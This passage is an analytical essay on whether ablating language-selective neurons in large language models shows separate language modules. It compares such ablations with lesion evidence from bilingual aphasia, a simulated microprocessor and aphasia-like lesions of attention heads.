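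If ten units are instead removed at random from a network of 80, each language loses 12.5% of its support on average, and the gap between the two losses has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 units removed from 8,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points, which illustrates Bullinaria and Chater's reply. But when the units are chosen because they favour language A, the expected gap is about 17 points in both networks.

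If an experimenter ablated thousands of random sets of units as a control, as the previous section suggested, those ablations might almost never produce a double dissociation in a large model. The experimenter could then reject the idea that ablating any set of that size would produce one, and conclude that the chosen units differ from the average in what they contribute. This would not show that the languages have separate modules, because the network in the example would give the same result.

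A stricter threshold makes the dissociation look cleaner, as the table shows.

| How far a unit must favour A | Units removed | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By more than 0.86 | 1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| By more than 0.5 | 12.5% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| By any amount | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

When the experimenter removes only 1% of units, A loses about twenty times as much as B, which alone could easily be mistaken for evidence of a dedicated system for A. In the last row, the network has lost every unit that favours A, yet it keeps a third of its support for A and has lost a third of its support for B. If each language had its own module, this lesion would remove all of A's support and none of B's. It therefore helps to keep enlarging the lesion and check whether the other language begins to lose support, though a very large lesion may also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to either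 language.

The example assumes that the experimenter can see how much each unit supports each language. In practice, experimenters choose units by their activity alone, so the argument holds only as far as activity predicts contribution. If activity were unrelated to contribution, the chosen units would be a random sample with respect to support, and each language would lose 12.5%. If activity matched support exactly in half of the units and was unrelated to it in the rest, the same selection would make A lose 16.7% and B lose 8.3%. A double dissociation produced by ablating language-selective units is therefore good evidence that a unit's selectivity is related to what it contributes.

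Units in a real model do not make independent contributions that simply add up, so we should not expect an experiment to produce these percentages. But the example shows that variation among units, and a researcher who selects the most extreme ones, are enough to produce the usual pattern of results.

### Transistors for Donkey Kong

An engineered device can show selective losses too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, then disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked which of the three games would still start.

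Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these stopped only one. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would usually count as a double dissociation, even though the chip has no part dedicated to either game. Its transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it uses an operation that the disabled transistor breaks.

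Jonas and Kording acknowledge large differences between a chip and a brain. Nearly half of the chip's transistors are individually essential to every game, whereas brains and language models usually tolerate small losses. This is a good reason not to apply the chip's proportions to a language model. It gives less support for inferring separate modules from a double dissociation, because a system that tolerates small losses can still have parts that matter more for one task than another without being used only for that task.

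A defender of lesion studies could also blame the choice of tasks. A game combines many operations, so no one should have expected it to correspond to one part of the chip. If the experimenters had run programs that only added numbers or only compared them, the lesions might have led them to the right circuits. This seems fair, and the same distinction applies to languages. The model may have a part for writing Chinese, as the chip has a circuit for addition, or writing Chinese may be like running Donkey Kong and use many general operations in its own proportions, and selective damage can occur in both cases.

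### Lesioning a language model to imitate aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies the clinical approach to language models, using two types of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is fragmented and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The experiments use only English and ablate attention heads, the components that work in parallel within an attention layer, so they are relevant to the method of inferring function from damage rather than to language-selective neurons.

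The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier gave any text a probability for each of five classes, including Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and "model scrambles", meaning garbled text that only a broken model produces. They then gave a model one of the two tasks and zeroed each head on its own to see how far the answer moved towards a given class, such as Broca's aphasia. Next they zeroed heads together, adding the most effective ones first, until the classifier gave Broca's aphasia a probability above one half. Finally, they restored any heads that they had not needed to zero.

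Across 11 models, this search found a Broca-like lesion in 15 of 22 attempts and a Wernicke-like lesion in 17 of 22. With 101 heads switched off, Llama-2-13B-chat produced fragments instead of its fluent Cinderella story, but still responded that it knew the story.

The paper concludes that such lesions isolate "discrete circuits governing distinct language functions". But the design almost guarantees that the two sets of lesions will look like a double dissociation. The classifier's five probabilities must sum to one, so the same answer cannot score above one half for both Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. The search also selected each set of heads for its effect on a single answer, a stronger form of selection than choosing units by their activity. Finding such sets shows that they exist, but their success on that answer does not test what the heads normally do.

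On new prompts, which are a fairer test, the lesions nearly always failed to reproduce the intended type. The Broca and Wernicke lesions reproduced it in 1 of 184 scored answers. The successful lesions did harm language more generally, with a median score of 4 out of 15 on short comprehension and repetition questions, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. The two types of lesion also shared many heads, with a median overlap of 54% of the smaller set. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too.

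The researchers also restored heads one at a time. For a typical lesion, restoring any one of 83% of its heads was enough to undo the effect, which the researchers take as a sign that the heads form a circuit. But 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles and only 13% were normal speech. Removing a random direction from the model's activity also undid the effect of nearly every lesion. It seems more likely that the aphasia-like answers were fragile and that almost any further disturbance would have changed them.

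We can therefore infer from this design that these heads matter for producing language and that removing the right combination can make one answer resemble a given type of aphasia, but not that one set of heads serves grammar and another serves meaning.

A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of a difference between the types. For each type of aphasia, the researchers averaged a model's activity on patients' transcripts, subtracted its average on transcripts from healthy speakers, and added the resulting direction to the activity of an undamaged model. The crossed pattern held up on prompts not used to choose the layer and strength. At least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it, but in only 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. They recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of 77 answers steered towards it and 9 of 76 steered towards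 Broca's. Yet the two interventions that produced these opposite effects were largely the same. The median cosine between their directions was between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model and task, where identical directions would score 1.

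## What does the loss of one language in bilingual patients show?

Some people who spoke two languages before a stroke can speak only one afterwards. This does not always mean that the stroke destroyed the other language. Some patients recovered a lost language too quickly for that, and others kept both languages but could no longer choose between them. Some early writers on these patients supposed that each language had its own place in the cortex and that the injury had destroyed one of those places. A researcher who switches off Chinese-selective units and finds that the model's Chinese deteriorates most might reason the same way.

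### How two languages recover

Clinicians distinguish several patterns of recovery from bilingual aphasia:

- Parallel: both languages suffer about equally, relative to how well the patient spoke them before, and return together.
- Differential: one language is worse affected than the other.
- Selective: one language never returns.
- Successive: one language starts to return only when the other has recovered as far as it will.
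- Antagonistic: one language gets worse as the other improves.

The neurolinguist Michel Paradis counted the patterns in 132 cases published between 1990 and 1999. Kuzmina, Goral and colleagues (2019) report in *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?* that he classed 81 (61%) as parallel, 24 (18%) as differential, 9 (7%) as selective and 6 (5%) as successive. The other 12 patients (9%) systematically blended their languages. These groups account for all 132 cases, so none showed antagonistic recovery.

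These percentages are weak evidence about bilingual people in general. Two group studies supplied 99 of the 132 cases, and their patients had all learned Spanish and either Catalan or Galician early in life. Parallel recovery is expected in people who have spoken two closely related languages since childhood. A later study also found parallel impairment in 13 of 20 speakers of Italian and Friulian, a language of north-eastern Italy. But it tested each patient separately for a difference between the languages, and at the usual 5% threshold twenty such tests will produce one false difference on average. Single-case reports probably overrepresent the loss of one language, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient with that pattern than one who has lost some of both.

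Kuzmina and colleagues pooled test scores from 119 stroke patients in more recent studies. On average, patients scored 10% better in their first language than in their second. Those who had learned the second before the age of seven showed no difference, while those who had learned it later scored 16% better in the first. Half of the cases before trimming came from studies that had not set out to compare the languages, and the type of study did not significantly affect the result, so the gap is less likely to come from researchers choosing striking patients.

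The gap may still be a resource artefact, in which one language fails first because it was already weaker before the stroke. Among late learners who had reportedly spoken both languages equally well, the first language was still 9% ahead. However, most of those reports were the patients' own ratings, and none of the studies had a formal test from before the stroke. Kuzmina and colleagues leave open how much of the gap the stroke caused.

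*Broca's biases in modern aphasiology* (2026) compares two nineteenth-century rules for which language would survive. Ribot's law predicts that it will be the language learned first, while Pitres's rule predicts that it will be the one most familiar at the time of the injury. The pooled scores partly support both. The first-language advantage disappeared in patients who had mostly used their second language, and the four patients who had spoken their second language better before the stroke still did afterwards. Neither rule requires the languages to be stored separately, since early learning and frequent use could both make a language more robust within a shared system.

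### Arabic one day, French the next

In 1982 Paradis, Goldblum and Abidi described two patients for whom the language they could speak kept changing. Sajid, Friston and colleagues (2020), in *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia*, retell the case of A.D., a 48-year-old nun fluent in French and Arabic who injured the left side of her brain in a moped accident in Morocco. At first she could not speak at all, and then she could say a few words of Arabic. After she moved to a hospital in France, she could speak and name pictures in only one language one day and only the other the next. Throughout, she understood both languages well and could repeat words in either.

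Her translation was even stranger. The table lists the days when the doctors tested it, counted from a period when her first language was the better one.

| Day | Better language for speaking and naming | Translation into first language | Translation into second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | Bad | Good |
| 3 | Second | Excellent | Poor |
| 11 | Second | Very poor | Very poor |
| 24 | Second, or equal | Poor | Poor |
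| 25 | Second, or equal | Poor | Good |

On days 2 and 3, A.D. translated well only into the language she could not otherwise use. There is less evidence for this paradox than for the alternation, since it appears on two days in her record and in one week in the other patient's. By day 25, she was translating better into one language, and she spoke that language at least as well as the other.

The patient's alternation between Arabic and French is enough to show that her injury had not erased either language. Paradis (1996), in *What bilingual aphasia tells us about language processing in the unilingual brain*, argues that if the injury had destroyed the tissue for Arabic, she could not have spoken it again the next day, when she had lost French instead. One night was too short for her to relearn Arabic or for another part of her brain to take it over. Paradis makes the same argument from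 languages that return after several months, but that evidence is weaker because months may be long enough for relearning.

### Access and control

If the patient still has the lost language, something must be keeping them from using it. In 1895 Pitres proposed that the injury had inhibited the language, temporarily or permanently. Paradis developed this into the activation threshold hypothesis. On this view, a word becomes available when the positive impulses it receives reach its threshold. Each use lowers the threshold, which then slowly rises until the next use. Understanding a word takes fewer impulses than saying it, partly because the sound of the word supplies some of them. Aphasia raises the thresholds of a whole system, which may be one language or just the grammar of one language.

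This explains how A.D. could understand a language that she could not speak, and it doesn't require a separate selector. The language is unavailable because its words, though all still stored, have become hard to activate.

David Green's account, first published in 1986, attributes the loss to a failure to control the language rather than damage to the language itself. A bilingual speaker's unused language never switches off completely, so a speaker of Arabic and French must suppress Arabic to name a picture in French. A patient who cannot do this cannot name the picture in French, even if her French is undamaged. Translating an Arabic word into French requires a different kind of suppression, because she must stop herself from repeating the Arabic word. Green supposed that each kind of suppression uses its own limited resource, which runs down with use and then recovers, so the language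 available to a patient could change from day to day.

The paradoxical translation favours Green's theory. If A.D.'s first language was too hard to activate for naming pictures on day 3, it is difficult to see how she translated into it so well. Hearing the word in her second language may have helped activate its equivalent in her first, but that would not explain why she translated badly into the language she could speak. Green can explain both results by letting one kind of suppression fail while the other works, but the theory is very flexible. With two kinds of suppression and two languages, there are four resources that may be high or low on any given day, and some combination will fit almost any record.

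Sajid, Green and colleagues tested a version of the idea in a computer simulation of naming, repetition and translation. They deleted no words and lowered only one setting, the confidence with which the model inferred the causes of what it heard, for one language at a time. Over nine simulated days, the damaged model reproduced the failures in naming and translation while repetition stayed intact, which shows that this pattern can arise without any loss of words. But the researchers alternated which language was affected, so the simulation does not explain why the impairment alternated between A.D.'s languages. They also say that other changes to the model might work equally well.

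### When both languages survive and the choice fails

On some days, A.D. could not use one of her languages. Other patients can use both languages, but not at the right time. In *Pathological switching between languages after frontal lesions in a bilingual patient*, Fabbro, Skrap and Aglioti (2000) distinguish two forms of this problem. In pathological mixing, a patient combines languages within an utterance. In pathological switching, each utterance is in one language, but the language changes between utterances.

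One bilingual patient, an engineer whose first language was Friulian and second was Italian, kept slipping into Friulian in conversation, even with people who spoke only Italian. *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals* describes his tumour as lying in the left prefrontal and medial frontal areas. He had no aphasia and handled clauses normally in both languages. Damage to a store of Italian would not explain his switching, since his Italian was intact.

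Mixing is harder to interpret, because a patient who cannot find a word in one language may borrow it from another. *Do subcortical structures control 'language selection' in polyglots?* (Abutalebi, Miozzo and Cappa, 2000) describes a woman who spoke Armenian, English and Italian and had a stroke in the white matter beside the left caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* (2022) quotes the start of her answer to a question about her daily life: "I can not comunicare con you". She might have used Italian there because she could not find the English words "communicate" and "with". But in the same short answer she said both "oggi" and "today", which mean the same thing, so at least one of her Italian words was not filling a gap in her English.

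Green and Abutalebi (2008) reviewed cases of damage to the frontal lobes and the structures beneath them, and concluded that the damage had affected how patients selected and controlled their languages. They did not think these cases showed that a second language has its own network.

The best evidence that a particular brain area affects which language a person speaks comes from an experiment that both excited and inhibited one area. Nardone and colleagues (2011) studied a bilingual patient who switched languages involuntarily after a stroke in the left frontal lobe. They applied magnetic pulses through the skull to the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and to two other sites for comparison. Excitatory pulses to the left prefrontal area briefly stopped the switching, while inhibitory pulses there temporarily increased the number of utterances in the unwanted language. This is stronger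 evidence than a lesion study provides, because the same patient improved or worsened depending on the type of pulse, but it comes from only one patient with an injured brain.

Aphasia can also largely spare the ability to choose a language. In *Voluntary Language Switching in the Context of Bilingual Aphasia* (2020), bilingual patients with mild to moderate aphasia switched languages as often as healthy speakers when they were free to use either. Fabbro's engineer showed the reverse pattern, with intact languages but impaired choice between them. Together, these findings suggest a double dissociation between knowing a language and choosing it. The comparison is loose, though, because someone can switch at a normal rate when either language is acceptable and still fail to keep to Italian with an Italian listener.

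Bilingual patients who have trouble controlling which language they speak can appear to have lost one. Ansaldo and Saidi (2014), in *Aphasia Therapy in the Age of Globalization*, describe E.M., who spoke Spanish and Italian and had damage around the left lenticular nucleus, another deep structure. When the therapist asked him to name pictures in Italian, he unintentionally named them in Spanish. An examiner who marked only correct Italian answers would have recorded a selective loss of Italian. After therapy in Italian, he gave Italian names when the therapist asked for Spanish ones. Therapy might have retaught him Italian words, but it is unlikely to have destroyed his Spanish ones, so it seems to have changed how he selected between the two languages.

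### Stimulating the cortex during surgery

Strokes and tumours damage whatever they reach, but a surgeon can test one small site at a time. Before removing tissue from an awake patient, the surgeon applies a weak current to a spot on the cortex and asks the patient to name pictures in each language in turn. If the current stops naming in only one language, the surgeon marks the site as specific to that language.

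Using this method, Lucas and colleagues (2004) found some sites where the current disrupted only one of a bilingual patient's languages and others where it disrupted both. The single-language sites look like good evidence that the languages are stored at least partly separately, but there are several reasons for caution.

The samples are small. *Epilepsy and Bilingualism* (2019), a systematic review, found ten studies that had mapped the languages of bilingual epilepsy patients by any method, with 71 patients in total. Proficiency also matters, because a current that slightly disturbs a site shared by both languages may stop naming in the weaker language but not in the stronger one.

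A patient may also fail to name a picture on one trial and succeed on the next. Suppose stimulating a shared site blocks naming half the time in either language, independently on each trial. If the surgeon tests each language once, the site will appear to serve only one of them in half of all cases. Repeated testing can expose such errors, but surgeons have limited time for it during an operation.

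Many of the patients also had tumours, which can cause the brain to reorganise its functions. *Transient selective aphasia in highly proficient bilinguals triggered by electrical stimulation* (2025) avoids much of this problem by studying two highly proficient Basque-Spanish speakers who switched languages daily and had only small, benign lesions. Stimulating the left superior temporal gyrus, on the upper side of the temporal lobe, still produced a brief aphasia in one language. Two patients are too few to show how common such sites are, but the evidence that they exist no longer comes only from brains that tumours may have reorganised.

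*Basque-Spanish Bilingual Aphasia* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the part of the word store damaged in its patient is organised without regard to language. The patient had particular trouble naming things with rare words, and this extra difficulty was equal in Basque and Spanish, although the patient failed on different words in each. Such damage could still look like the loss of one language in someone who rarely used that language, because most of its words would be rare for that person.

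If stimulating a site reliably disrupts only Basque, the site could help store Basque words or help keep Spanish from taking over. A patient who fails to produce the Basque word may fall silent or say the Spanish one, since stimulation has sometimes made patients switch languages. Counting both responses simply as failures discards evidence that could distinguish the two explanations.

We therefore cannot tell from a selective deficit alone whether the damage hit a store or a selector. Evidence like A.D.'s could help with an ablated language model, but it needs adapting because Chinese will return when the experimenter switches the units back on, whatever those units do. If changing only the prompt brought Chinese back while the units were still off, the ablation could not have erased it.

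## What is damaged when units selective for one language are switched off?

Tang and colleagues obtained an answer about Everest with the model's Chinese-selective units off. The answer's first sentence gave the mountain's name in full, 珠穆朗瑪峰, but the model later wrote Latin letters for two of those characters. The units were off the whole time, so the ablation had not erased the characters.

The repetition penalty that Tang and colleagues used when generating the text may have contributed to the slip. It lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, so when the damaged model wrote the name again, the right characters were penalized in addition to any effect of losing the units. The intact model did not have to repeat the name, since its second sentence said only that the climber stood on the top of the mountain.

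One answer from a model cannot show what switching off units selective for one language usually damages. Larger experiments compare many texts in several languages, and their results depend on how the researchers chose the units.

### How LAPE selects units

Tang and colleagues chose their units by LAPE, the entropy of a neuron's rescaled activation frequencies. With three languages, the score ranges from zero for a neuron active in only one to $\log 3$ (1.10) for a neuron equally active in all three. The neurons in this table are invented.

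| Neuron | Active on Chinese tokens | Active on Japanese tokens | Active on French tokens | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| B | 6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 3% | 0.79 |
| D | 90% | 80% | 85% | 1.10 |

Neuron A's rescaled shares are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which contribute 0.087, 0.141 and 0.141 to the entropy. Neuron B is inactive on 94% of Chinese tokens but has the same score, because rescaling discards the overall level of activity.

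Tang and colleagues used an activity threshold to exclude neurons like B. They took the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores and required each to have an activation probability in at least one language above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In Llama 2 70B, this meant being active on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens. A neuron counted towards every language in which it passed the threshold, so one like C could count as both Chinese and Japanese.

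This procedure selected about 23,000 neurons in the 70B model. Each language had between 4,980 and 6,154, except English, which had 836. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the model, making up about 90% of the training text. But LAPE may also have missed some, since it counts only activations above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used a different method and found 188 English-selective neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 70% of which had a negative average activation on English text. The activity of these neurons distinguished English from the other languages, but in a range that LAPE does not count.

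Most of the neurons that Tang and colleagues selected were close to the model's input or output. The second of the 80 layers had about 7,000, each of the last four had more than 1,000, and layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. The researchers propose that the early layers convert text from each language into a shared representation and that the late layers convert it back into the language's own tokens. On this account, the neurons are closer to stores of knowledge about each language than to a selector of the output language. This also fits the researchers' initial hypothesis that a model's language-specific regions handle vocabulary, grammar and idioms.

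### Selecting units without comparing languages

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, selected units by their effect on the model. They defined a neuron broadly, as any row or column of a weight matrix, which includes parts of the attention mechanism. For each document $c$, they measured how much the output of a layer changed when they zeroed a neuron $N$ in it:

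$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input for that document, $T(h)$ is its normal output and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ is its output without the neuron. A neuron counted as Spanish if its importance exceeded a threshold for every document in a Spanish collection. The method never compares Spanish with another language, so a neuron can count as Spanish even if the model needs it for all text.

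Zhao and colleagues then zeroed about 0.13% of the neurons in two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, and scored the models' summaries of articles by their overlap with reference summaries. Vicuna's average score over French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and its Chinese score fell from 61.1 to exactly zero. Mistral's average fell from 25.8 to 0.21. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, the averages barely changed, at 26.7 for Vicuna and 25.7 for Mistral.

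The selected neurons are clearly necessary for this task, but the result is not a dissociation. Zhao and colleagues report each language's summary scores only after ablating that language's own neurons, so we cannot tell whether ablating the Spanish neurons would also damage French summaries.

They did compare languages in a reading comprehension test, zeroing the neurons in one group of layers at a time. When they zeroed Vicuna's Spanish neurons in the middle layers, the Spanish score fell by 27.1 points and the English score by 28.0. They interpret the English drop as a sign that the model solves problems in English whatever language the question is in. It could equally mean that their method had selected neurons needed for both languages.

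Damage to the early layers was more specific. Zeroing the Chinese neurons in Vicuna's first eight layers lowered the Chinese score by about 11 points and left the English score unchanged. However, Zhao and colleagues tried the first four, six and eight layers on the same Chinese test and chose eight because it gave the largest loss in Chinese with little effect on English. Zeroing the neurons in only the first six layers lowered the Chinese score by just 0.4 points. For German, the score fell by 9.6 points and the English score by about 2, which is better evidence because they did not use the German result to choose the number of layers.

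Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of overlap with English. In Mistral, zeroing each language's neurons everywhere except in the attention parts of the middle layers cut maths scores by an average of 8.0 points in languages other than English. When they left alone the neurons that also counted as English, the loss was still 6.1 points, and English barely changed. Although the method never compares languages, it seems to have picked out many neurons that matter less to English.

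### The founding experiment

Tang and colleagues tested specificity more systematically. They used Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and a version of BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mixture of languages, and ran further checks on Mistral, OPT and Phi-2. They zeroed the neurons for one language at a time and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia in every language. They used only text from after September 2022 so that Llama 2 and BLOOM could not have trained on it.

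Tang and colleagues measured perplexity in each test language after each ablation. The large rises were mainly in the language whose neurons had been ablated. No other way of choosing neurons gave as clear a pattern. For example, when they chose neurons by average activation strength instead of activation frequency, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also harmed the model's Spanish.

The exceptions mostly involved languages with something in common. Ablating the neurons selected for either Chinese or Japanese also harmed the other language, and about a quarter of the neurons selected for the two languages were the same. Tang and colleagues zeroed the French neurons while gradually raising the share of neurons they counted as language-specific from zero to 10%. French perplexity rose considerably, and Spanish was the only other language harmed much.

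In the invented network without modules, a larger lesion also reduced support for the second language. The French-Spanish pair resembles that network more than the French-Chinese pair does. The comparison is loose because perplexity does not measure how much support a language has lost.

### Ratings as dissociation data

Tang and colleagues also had Llama 2 70B answer open questions in six languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings, with the ablated language in the first column.

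| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 3.34 |
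| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.59 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 2.84 |

Chinese and Spanish show a clear double dissociation. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score by 1.84 points and the Spanish score by 0.55, while zeroing the Spanish neurons lowers them by 0.79 and 1.50. The dissociation also holds when the two lesions are compared on the same language. Chinese scores 2.46 after the Chinese lesion and 3.51 after the Spanish one, while Spanish scores 2.96 after the Chinese lesion and 2.01 after the Spanish one. Both lesions lower both scores, so the figures also contain a reversed association, as the invented perplexities for Chinese and French did.

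The Spanish lesion lowers the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50, so it seems to harm French more. But Spanish loses a larger percentage of its score, 43% compared with 39% for French, because its score was lower to begin with. Comparing how the two lesions affect French avoids the choice between points and percentages. French scores 2.50 after its own lesion and 2.57 after the Spanish one. Random ablation moved the Indonesian score by 0.26, so a difference of 0.07 is no evidence that the two lesions affect French differently.

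Six languages make 15 pairs. In the other 14, each language scores more than 0.26 lower after its own lesion than after the other's. French and Vietnamese barely exceed that threshold, since the smaller of their two differences is 0.27. The 0.26 is only a rough guide to the noise, because it is the largest of six changes and the table gives no margins of error. Still, the whole pattern would be hard to attribute to chance.

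However, each lesion also lowered the score of every other language, by an average of 0.63 points, compared with 1.39 for its own language. Random ablation left the average across languages almost unchanged, so the number of missing neurons does not explain the wider damage. The Vietnamese lesion lowered the scores for Spanish (1.02) and French (1.00) slightly more than the score for Vietnamese (0.96), so its effects alone give no reason to call the neurons Vietnamese. Comparing the lesions does give a reason, because no other lesion lowered the Vietnamese score as much.

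These ratings are therefore good evidence that, for most pairs, the two languages depend on the selected neurons to different degrees. They are weaker evidence that the model has parts dedicated to single languages, because choosing the most selective neurons can produce a double dissociation even in a network without modules, and the widespread losses suggest that many of these neurons also contribute to other languages.

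### Chinese neurons that are also Japanese

The September 2026 study that found the negative English neurons, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, repeated the ablations in newer models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Its selection method uses all of a neuron's activation values, where LAPE uses only how often they exceed zero. For each pair of languages, it plots how often the neuron takes each value and measures the area that the two curves share:

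$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

An overlap of 1 means the neuron behaves identically in both languages, and 0 means its values never coincide. The method then splits the seven languages into the two groups that overlap least and keeps the neurons whose groups are furthest apart. The smaller group becomes the neuron's label, which can be one language, such as French, or several, such as Chinese and Japanese.

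The next table shows the factor by which perplexity rose on Wikipedia text in the ablated language. The last two columns use the same neurons but replace their activity with different values. The "average" is each neuron's average activity over the other six languages.

| Language | LAPE neurons, set to zero | Newly selected neurons, set to zero | Newly selected neurons, set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
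| English | 1.00 | 1.01 | 4.33 |
| Chinese | 1.32 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| French | 1.13 | 1.35 | 3.35 |
| Spanish | 1.07 | 1.18 | 6.32 |
| Vietnamese | 1.50 | 2.41 | 5.27 |
| Indonesian | 1.27 | 1.52 | 1.83 |
| Japanese | 5.61 | 2.30 | 4.93 |

When the researchers used the averages, mean perplexity on the other languages rose by less than 1%, a much more selective effect than Tang and colleagues' ratings showed. To check whether the damage simply reflected how far they had pushed the neurons, the researchers also shifted random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised perplexity by only about 1%, equally in the target language and the others.

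The size of the damage depends heavily on the replacement value. Setting the English neurons to zero had almost no effect, while setting them to the average made English perplexity more than four times as high. The paper's explanation is that these neurons are normally close to zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes little. That does not obviously explain the Spanish result, because the average replacement value there was about −0.01, already close to zero. But that figure is a mean over 616 neurons. The two replacement values may differ greatly for a few of them, and those few may have caused most of the damage.

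Chinese is the exception in the last column, since replacing the activity of its neurons had almost no effect. The new method found only 27 neurons selective for Chinese alone. Another 376, or 93.3% of all the neurons it associated with Chinese, were selective for groups of languages that included Chinese. The largest group, of 232 neurons, distinguished Chinese and Japanese from the other five languages. Replacing their activity multiplied perplexity by about 3.5 in Chinese and 2.5 in Japanese.

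This pattern appears in more than one model. In SmolLM3-3B, 88.1% of the Chinese neurons were shared, compared with 83.4% in Qwen3-4B, which has had much more training in Chinese. In Llama 3.1 70B, switching off the neurons selective for Chinese alone again did little damage to Chinese, while switching off those it shares with Japanese did much more. The paper attributes the shared neurons to the characters that the two writing systems have in common.

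If so, these neurons look more like part of a store than a selector. They could hardly determine whether the model outputs Chinese or Japanese, because their activity is similar in both, but they might still help determine whether it outputs one of those two or a language like French. An experimenter who calls them "Chinese neurons" and tests them only against European languages would miss the overlap with Japanese and probably report a clean dissociation.

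Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found especially selective damage. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in three models, zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for each, and subtracted the damage from zeroing as many random neurons. On average, each ablation made perplexity on its own kind of text between 6 and 29 times as high, with almost no effect on the other kinds. In Mistral 7B, the Chinese ablation multiplied Chinese perplexity by more than 5,000 and raised English perplexity by about 1%. The comparison included no closely related languages, and the damage might have been less selective if Japanese or Portuguese had been tested too.

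Armstrong and colleagues applied the same procedure to groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. The damage was much less specific than it was for languages. The average loss of accuracy on the ablated group was at most 2.4 times the loss on the others, and no neuron had more than 60% of its total activity on one group. So ablating the most selective 2% of neurons does not guarantee that the damage will fall almost entirely on the target group. The active neurons differ more between languages than between subjects, as one might expect given that languages also differ in most of their tokens.

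But even a very selective neuron can be needed for other tasks. Zeroing the code-selective neurons cut scores on maths problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random ablation did. Zeroing the English-selective neurons made little difference in two of the three models. The maths scores are noisy (random ablation raised one model's score by 5 points), but the drop from zeroing the code-selective neurons was large in all three models.

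*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) uses "language-selective units" in another sense, to mean units that respond to language in general. It identified these units in 18 models using a neuroscientific test for the brain's language system. Ablating them caused severe deficits in language tasks, while ablating random units did not. This supports a distinction between language and other abilities, such as reasoning. It cannot show how a model separates French from Chinese, because a unit that responds to language in general may serve both equally.

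### What the scores measure

Nearly all of these results concern competence in a language. They say little about which language the model would write.

Perplexity depends only on the probability that the model gives to each actual next token of an existing text. If an ablation halves that probability throughout a Chinese text, from 50% to 25%, perplexity doubles. It doubles whether the lost probability goes to other Chinese words, in which case the model would write worse Chinese, or to English words, in which case it might switch to English.

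The accuracy tests in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* are no more informative about this. Replacing the activity of a language's neurons lowered accuracy in that language by an average of 4.9 points on a reading test and 9.4 points on maths problems, with almost no change in the other languages. On the reading test, the researchers compared the probabilities of four given answers, so the model did not have to choose a language. On the maths problems, they took the last number in the response as the answer, so a Chinese problem solved correctly in English would have counted as correct.

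Zhao and colleagues at least had the model write summaries, but they scored them by overlap with a reference summary. A fluent English summary of a Chinese article would score close to zero against a Chinese reference, and so would gibberish. Zhao and colleagues say that the ablated models failed to produce meaningful content, which points to damage rather than a switch of language.

GPT-4's ratings of the answers from Llama 2 70B depended surprisingly little on the language of the answers, even before any ablation. Only 40% of the intact model's answers to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian, but the average rating for all its answers to those questions was 4.16, the third highest of the six languages. Japanese had the lowest average rating, 2.86, although 79% of the answers to Japanese questions were in Japanese. Tang and colleagues report how often the answers were in the right language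 for the intact model and after activating units, but not after ablating them. If an ablation had turned the remaining Indonesian answers into good English ones, the average rating might hardly have changed.

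## Do these interventions change which language comes out?

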